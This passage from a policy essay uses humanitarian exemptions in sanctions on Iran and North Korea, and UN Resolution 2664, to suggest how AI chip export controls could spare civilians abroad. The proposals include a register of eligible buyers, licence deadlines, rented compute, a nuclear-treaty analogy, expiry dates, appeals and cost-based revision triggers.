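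Medicines stayed exempt when Western governments extended their sanctions to Iran's banks in 2012, but patients found them harder to get. *The Impact of the Sanctions Made Against Iran* compared the stocks of 40 Tehran pharmacies in the summers of 2012 and 2013. The share that could supply all the essential asthma medicines fell from 60% to 28%. The study had no comparison group, and Iran's currency lost much of its value over the same year, so the banking sanctions may not explain the whole fall.

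The availability of locally made asthma medicines in Iran fell by 42%, compared with 19% for imported ones. According to *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians’ Right to Health*, Iran makes about 96% of its medicines by volume, but its factories depend on foreign raw materials and quality-control technology, which were not exempt. Even importers of exempt goods had trouble paying for them. Cheraghali (2013), in *Impacts of international sanctions on Iranian pharmaceutical market*, explains that restrictions on payments and insurance forced Iranian companies to pay cash in advance.

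A shipment of medicine needs a seller, a bank, an insurer and a shipping company, and any of them can refuse. If each agrees four times out of five, and they decide independently, only 41% (0.8⁴) of lawful shipments go ahead. An exemption for the goods may reassure the seller but not the other three.

The same thing happened after the United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018. Human Rights Watch (2019) found that a European company had refused to sell Iranians special bandages for a disease that makes the skin blister, and that two banks had turned down humanitarian payments. The Norwegian Refugee Council spent a year looking for a bank that would transfer donors' money to Iran for its work with Afghan refugees there. A lawyer for Iran's thalassaemia patients told The Intercept (2023) that banks and health companies openly said they refused because they feared American penalties.

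Steven Mnuchin, then US treasury secretary, said that Washington was committed to the flow of humanitarian aid and blamed Iranians' suffering on their own government's mismanagement. According to Crisis Group, Brian Hook, the US special representative for Iran, argued that foreign banks would trust Iranian customers more if Iran made its financial sector transparent. Madarang (2020), *US envoy for Iran Brian Hook says the Iranian government manipulates humanitarian*, reported that in January 2020 Hook announced the first payment through a humanitarian channel in Switzerland and accused Iran's government of diverting aid to its elite. Iran's mission to the UN replied that the new channel was the best evidence against American claims about food and medicine.

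Hook had a point about the banks, because a bank that can't tell who owns its customer has good reason to refuse the business. But Washington would probably not have needed a special channel if the exemption had been working, and in 2023 it set up another one in Qatar. In 2019 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that worsening conditions would lead Iranians to rise up, so a bank's lawyers might well have doubted that the US government would forgive an honest mistake.

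Iran is short of hundreds of medicines again, according to Euronews' *War, sanctions and inflation leave Iran short of hundreds of medicines* (2026). But Iran has been at war with the United States and Israel, the US Navy is blockading its ports, and its currency has lost half its value, so we can't judge from the 2026 shortages how well the exemption works.

### North Korea: aid that waited for approval

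In 2017 the UN banned exports of machinery, vehicles and metals to North Korea. The ban covered any item with a metal part, including syringes, sterilisers and water pumps. Aid organisations could ask a Security Council committee to exempt their shipments, one project at a time.

*The Human Costs and Gendered Impact of Sanctions on North Korea* (Féron, Eriksson Fortier and colleagues, 2019) reports that UN experts examined 25 exemption requests and found waits of months for water systems, ambulances and emergency childbirth equipment. An exemption lasted six months, but buying and delivering the goods usually took nine to twelve. Organisations had to ship everything together where possible, and changing a supplier or route might void the exemption. North Korean farms and hospitals could not apply.

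Féron and colleagues estimate that 3,968 people died in 2018 because UN aid programmes fell short. They took the number of people whom the UN had planned to reach and did not, and multiplied it by the published effect of each kind of aid on death rates. They attribute only 535 of the deaths, about one in seven, to waiting for exemptions. To get that figure they assumed that the wait took up 99 days of the year and that the programmes ran at half capacity meanwhile:

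$$3{,}968 \times \frac{99}{365} \times 0.5 \approx 538$$

The gap between 538 and 535 comes from rounding. Lack of money explains the rest, since donors gave only 24% of the $111 million the UN requested for that year.

A campaign for peace with North Korea commissioned the report, and the 50% is a guess. But the estimate leaves out the aid organisations that gave up and the hospitals that could not apply. The delays probably killed people, but nobody knows whether they killed 100 or 2,000. By August 2019, the UN's experts had found that the committee was approving requests much faster after publishing guidelines for applicants.

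### Resolution 2664

In December 2022 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which lets aid organisations make payments and supply goods that meet basic human needs without asking for approval each time, even if a person or group under a UN asset freeze is involved. It applies to UN agencies, large humanitarian organisations and charities in UN-coordinated appeals, which have to make reasonable efforts to minimise any benefit to that person or group. The permission covers only asset freezes, so an organisation that wants to send a pump to North Korea still needs the sanctions committee's approval.

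*Safeguarding Humanitarian Action from the Unintended Effects of Sanctions* (Debarre, 2024) evaluated the resolution's first two years. In the months after the vote, banks investigated 40% fewer of the Norwegian Refugee Council's payments. By November 2023, however, the organisation reported that risk avoidance by banks had risen by 300%, probably because of events elsewhere and the habits of the large banks that pass payments between countries. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't show whether the organisation was better or worse off than before the resolution.

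Other changes were clearer. An organisation in Yemen got a bank to release blocked payments by explaining the exemption to the bank's head of compliance. Money-transfer companies in Libya and north-western Syria began to serve aid organisations they had previously refused, and medicine suppliers became easier to find in Yemen. The EU added exemptions to 34 of its 41 sanctions regimes. Change can be very slow, though. One organisation said that a 2010 exemption for Somalia had only recently altered how banks and suppliers behaved.

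During the negotiations, some states feared that armed groups would divert the aid, but aid organisations, governments and UN sanctions experts all told Debarre they had seen no evidence of this. Aid organisations have little reason to look hard for it, and the Irish government, which had led the negotiations with the United States, paid for the evaluation. The UN's experts had no such stake, which makes the finding more credible.

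In December 2024 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to remove the two-year limit on the humanitarian exemption from its ISIL and al-Qaida sanctions, according to The Global Observatory's *An Indefinite Humanitarian Carve-out for the ISIL/al-Qaida UN Sanctions Regime* (2024). Aid organisations must now try to eliminate, or at least minimise, benefits to listed groups, and the UN's relief chief must report on how the exemption affects the people who receive aid. Banks still apply the exemption inconsistently, according to a study for the Dutch foreign ministry summarised in the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *UN Security Council Adopts Humanitarian Carve-Out*.

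### How long American licences take

Most proposals for sparing civilians from chip controls rely on licences, so it matters how fast officials decide them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average processing time of 62 days in 2025, with about 30,500 applications processed. The bureau points out that this is within the legal limit of 90 days and that the government was shut down for 43 days, but the average was 38 days in 2023. Senator Warren noted in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the Commerce Department had lost roughly a fifth of its staff.

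Exporters of chips and other advanced technology report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 technology companies early in 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports a survey of companies that trade with China. For sales to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* gives figures from the chip industry's trade association.

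| Source | Which licences | How long they took |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | All that it processed in 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Transport Topics | Chips for allies, first half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| CSIS | Those of 31 technology companies | More than 180 days on average at 56% of companies |
| CSIS | Companies that mainly sell to China | Median of 210 days, against 135 for the others |
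| US-China Business Council | Applications still pending in 2026 | One to two years in some cases |

These figures can all be true. The bureau's average covers only the applications it has processed, so an application left undecided for a year doesn't count until officials decide it. Companies told CSIS that officials seemed to be holding licences for China at the last stage until the bureau's leaders settled their policy. The survey also went out through industry associations, and companies with complaints were more likely to answer.

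The six-month wait that the invented country's buyers faced is therefore long by official figures but ordinary for these companies. Each day of waiting for the country's 8,000 permitted chips costs civilians about $99,000 (7,200 chips × $5,000 ÷ 365), so a 62-day wait costs them $6.1 million and a 210-day wait nearly $21 million.

Some companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections at the bureau just to learn the status of an application. A university abroad cannot do that. Of the companies that answered, 94% had more than 500 employees, and neither survey covered the foreign buyers.

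### Drafting choices for compute

Standing permissions suit buyers whom officials can identify in advance. Resolution 2664 works this way by naming the kinds of organisation it covers. For chips, a public register could list hospitals, universities and public research centres that may buy up to a set amount without applying. However, a front company might get onto the register, or a real hospital might resell its chips. The lack of reported diversion under Resolution 2664 is only mildly reassuring, because a sack of flour is of little use to a weapons programme, while an accelerator sells for about $25,000. Case-by-case review makes diversion harder, but officials can abuse it by refusing buyers through silence or by answering the best-connected first. It makes sense for orders of thousands of chips.

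**Allowed or forbidden uses.** A list of allowed uses leaves out whatever its drafters forget. Iran's medicine factories lacked raw materials for this reason. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, US rules for North Korea let exporters send basic medicines without a licence but require one for medical devices and their replacement parts. An exemption for a hospital's AI server should therefore also cover its network switches, spare parts, software updates and repairs. A list of forbidden uses, such as Iraq's Goods Review List, avoids this problem, but buyers can lie about how they use a server more easily than how they use a pump, because the same server can analyse medical scans by day and do military work at night. It would be better to combine a list of eligible buyers with a short list of forbidden uses and random audits.

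American rules on Cuba let a person send one gift parcel a month, worth up to $800, to an individual or an independent charity. Cuban hospitals do not qualify because the state runs them. An exemption for small chip orders that excluded public institutions would be just as useless in most countries, so drafters should instead exclude military hospitals and weapons laboratories by name.

A smaller allowance is harder for smugglers to exploit. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of about 1,700 chips a year, an army that wanted 10,000 H100s could have bought them in one year through six front companies. With an allowance of 64 chips, it would need 157 front companies, and officials would have a good chance of catching some of them. A hospital with three eight-chip servers would still be well within the limit. A group that used all 64 chips to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 would need about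 five years. Officials should add up the orders of all buyers with the same owner, so that a company can't get around the limit by splitting its order among subsidiaries.

Under US rules for exports to Cuba, an exporter of farm goods notifies the government and can ship if it does not object within 11 business days. Officials could use the same method for AI chip orders somewhat above the small-order allowance. Starting the clock only when an application is complete would keep applicants from abusing the deadline with vague forms, and capping each company's pending applications would keep them from flooding the office. Officials could also abuse the deadline by waiting until the last day and refusing every application they have not read, so they should have to give a specific reason for each refusal and publish the number of refusals.

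Large orders need a different remedy, because automatic approval at an understaffed agency would let through dangerous sales along with harmless ones. In April 2026 two members of Congress, Meeks and the Republican Darrell Issa, introduced a bill to make the bureau decide within 90 days, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. But a deadline alone does little, since the existing rules already set that limit and companies say officials miss it. The bill's requirement of an outside audit would probably help more. When the bureau misses the deadline on a large order, the case could go to a named senior official, who would have to decide it within two weeks.

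**Written assurances.** Debarre suggests that governments give banks "letters of comfort" promising not to pursue them for certain dealings with aid organisations and to reduce the penalty for an honest mistake. A chip rule could promise the same to banks, distributors and cloud companies that check their customers in a stated way. A company with such a letter might ignore warning signs, so the promise should not protect anyone who knew of a diversion or avoided finding out. It should also continue to cover deals made before a policy change, or cautious lawyers will disregard it.

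Officials can also give notice before restrictions take effect. In January 2024 the United States announced new sanctions on the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen, but waited 30 days before applying them so that aid organisations and banks could prepare. Long notice of chip restrictions would let smugglers stock up too, so officials should announce only the exemption early. They could open the register of hospitals and universities a month before the restriction starts.

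### Supplying computing instead of chips

A country that cannot buy enough chips might still rent them. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, propose that Washington help American cloud companies build data centres in countries such as Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In return, these governments would align their export controls with America's, meet security standards and remove Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems. This would benefit Washington because a supplier can limit or stop access to rented computing, but not to chips it has sold.

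The same feature is the main risk for the customer, as Anthropic's users found in June 2026. Lu and Winter-Levy also acknowledge that many governments want data centres under their own control, and that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia charge 20–40% less than American ones.

If the invented country's civilians could rent the chips they cannot buy, at a price that left them as well off as owners, the cap would cause them no loss. Paying their rent would be a poor use of public money, because the 10,800 missing chips would cost $259 million a year at $2.74 an hour, almost five times the $54 million loss. Donated capacity works better as a small programme for those who can't pay. Renting 500 chips for hospitals and universities would cost about $12 million a year. Such a programme depends on donors, who can lose interest, as happened with the UN's programmes in North Korea.

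Governments struck a larger bargain of this kind over nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can share it agree to help.

Under the bargain, countries that could not have developed nuclear technology alone got power stations, research reactors and radiotherapy. The International Atomic Energy Agency also helped wipe out the tsetse fly on Zanzibar's main island in the 1990s by releasing sterilised males. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and threats are part of the reason there are so few, but suppliers also sometimes used civilian technology as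 leverage. In the mid-1970s South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium after the United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors.

The system of sharing nuclear technology for civilian purposes also failed to prevent some weapons programmes. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, in exchange for a promise of peaceful use, but nobody inspected the reactor. Iraq did accept inspections, but it also ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then asked members to let it look beyond declared sites, but it could not require them to agree.

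Political scientists still disagree about whether civilian nuclear technology, on balance, makes countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because they had more to lose from sanctions.

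Rented computing would be easier to control than nuclear exports in one respect, since the supplier keeps the chips and can cut off a customer in seconds, whereas Canada could not take back the reactor it supplied to India. But misuse is harder to detect, because a finished computation leaves no material to measure, while inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing. An agreement on compute would therefore depend on the cloud company's records and on customers' consent to checks.

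It would also need a guarantee of supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019 for members whose normal supply fails for political reasons. A similar reserve of computing capacity, spread over several companies and countries, could keep a Kenyan hospital's software running if Washington or one supplier cut off the hospital's access.

### Expiry, published costs, appeals and triggers

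Expiry dates should apply to restrictions rather than exemptions. Debarre found that the two-year limit in Resolution 2664 made aid organisations, banks and officials reluctant to change their practices, since the exemption might soon lapse. A hospital choosing an imaging system to use for five years would hesitate for the same reason.

Expiry dates on restrictions have weaknesses too. The US export control law lapsed in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until Congress passed a new law in 2018. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless every member state agrees to renew them, and Hungary used the deadlines to bargain for concessions. For a chip rule, a term of two or three years would leave time to collect evidence. To renew the rule, officials should have to publish an estimate of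 its civilian cost and state what it has prevented, and give any secret details to a legislative committee.

The United States publishes a yearly report on its export controls, which by law must cover topics including national security, American technological leadership and help for exporters. None of the required topics concerns civilians abroad. Adding one that does would fill the gap, and the UN relief chief's new duty to report on the people who receive aid is a precedent. In June 2026 Meeks proposed that the bureau also report how many applications had been pending for 90 days or more, and why (House Rules Committee, 2026). This would show long waits that the present average does not. Congress would have to insist on receiving the report, though, since Warren was still asking for the 2024 one in July 2026.

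A country such as Brazil, which the US government put on its list of diversion risks without publishing evidence, also needs a way to object. The UN Ombudsperson, an independent official, has reviewed requests from people on the ISIL and al-Qaida sanctions list since 2010 and could serve as a model. When the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the name is removed after 60 days unless the sanctions committee agrees unanimously to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. For chips, a panel outside the licensing agency could hear a government's case, see the evidence of diversion and recommend a change that takes effect unless a senior official overrules it in writing. Because a government might exaggerate the harm or use the hearing to learn how officials detect smuggling, the panel should check the harm independently and avoid revealing intelligence sources to the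 applicant.

Officials can also decide in advance how much harm would make them revise the rule. A sensible level is the one at which the restriction stops being worth its cost:

$$L^* = \Delta p \times H$$

Here *L\** is the yearly civilian loss that triggers a revision, Δ*p* is how much officials expect the restriction to lower the yearly probability of an attack, and *H* is the harm the attack would do. If officials think the invented country's cap lowers the yearly probability of a $10 billion attack by 0.8 percentage points, the trigger is 0.008 × $10 billion, or $80 million a year. The central estimate of the civilian loss, $54 million, is below the trigger. If half the civilian buyers turned out to have no access to older chips, the loss would be $91.8 million and officials would have to revise the cap.

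Estimates of yearly loss arrive late, and the target's government can distort them. Officials should also tie the small-order allowance to something they can measure themselves each month, such as how long hospitals and universities wait for licenses. For example, the allowance could double automatically when the median wait passed 60 days and stay doubled until the backlog cleared. If the government imposing the controls wanted to keep the allowance small, it would have a reason to hire more licensing staff.
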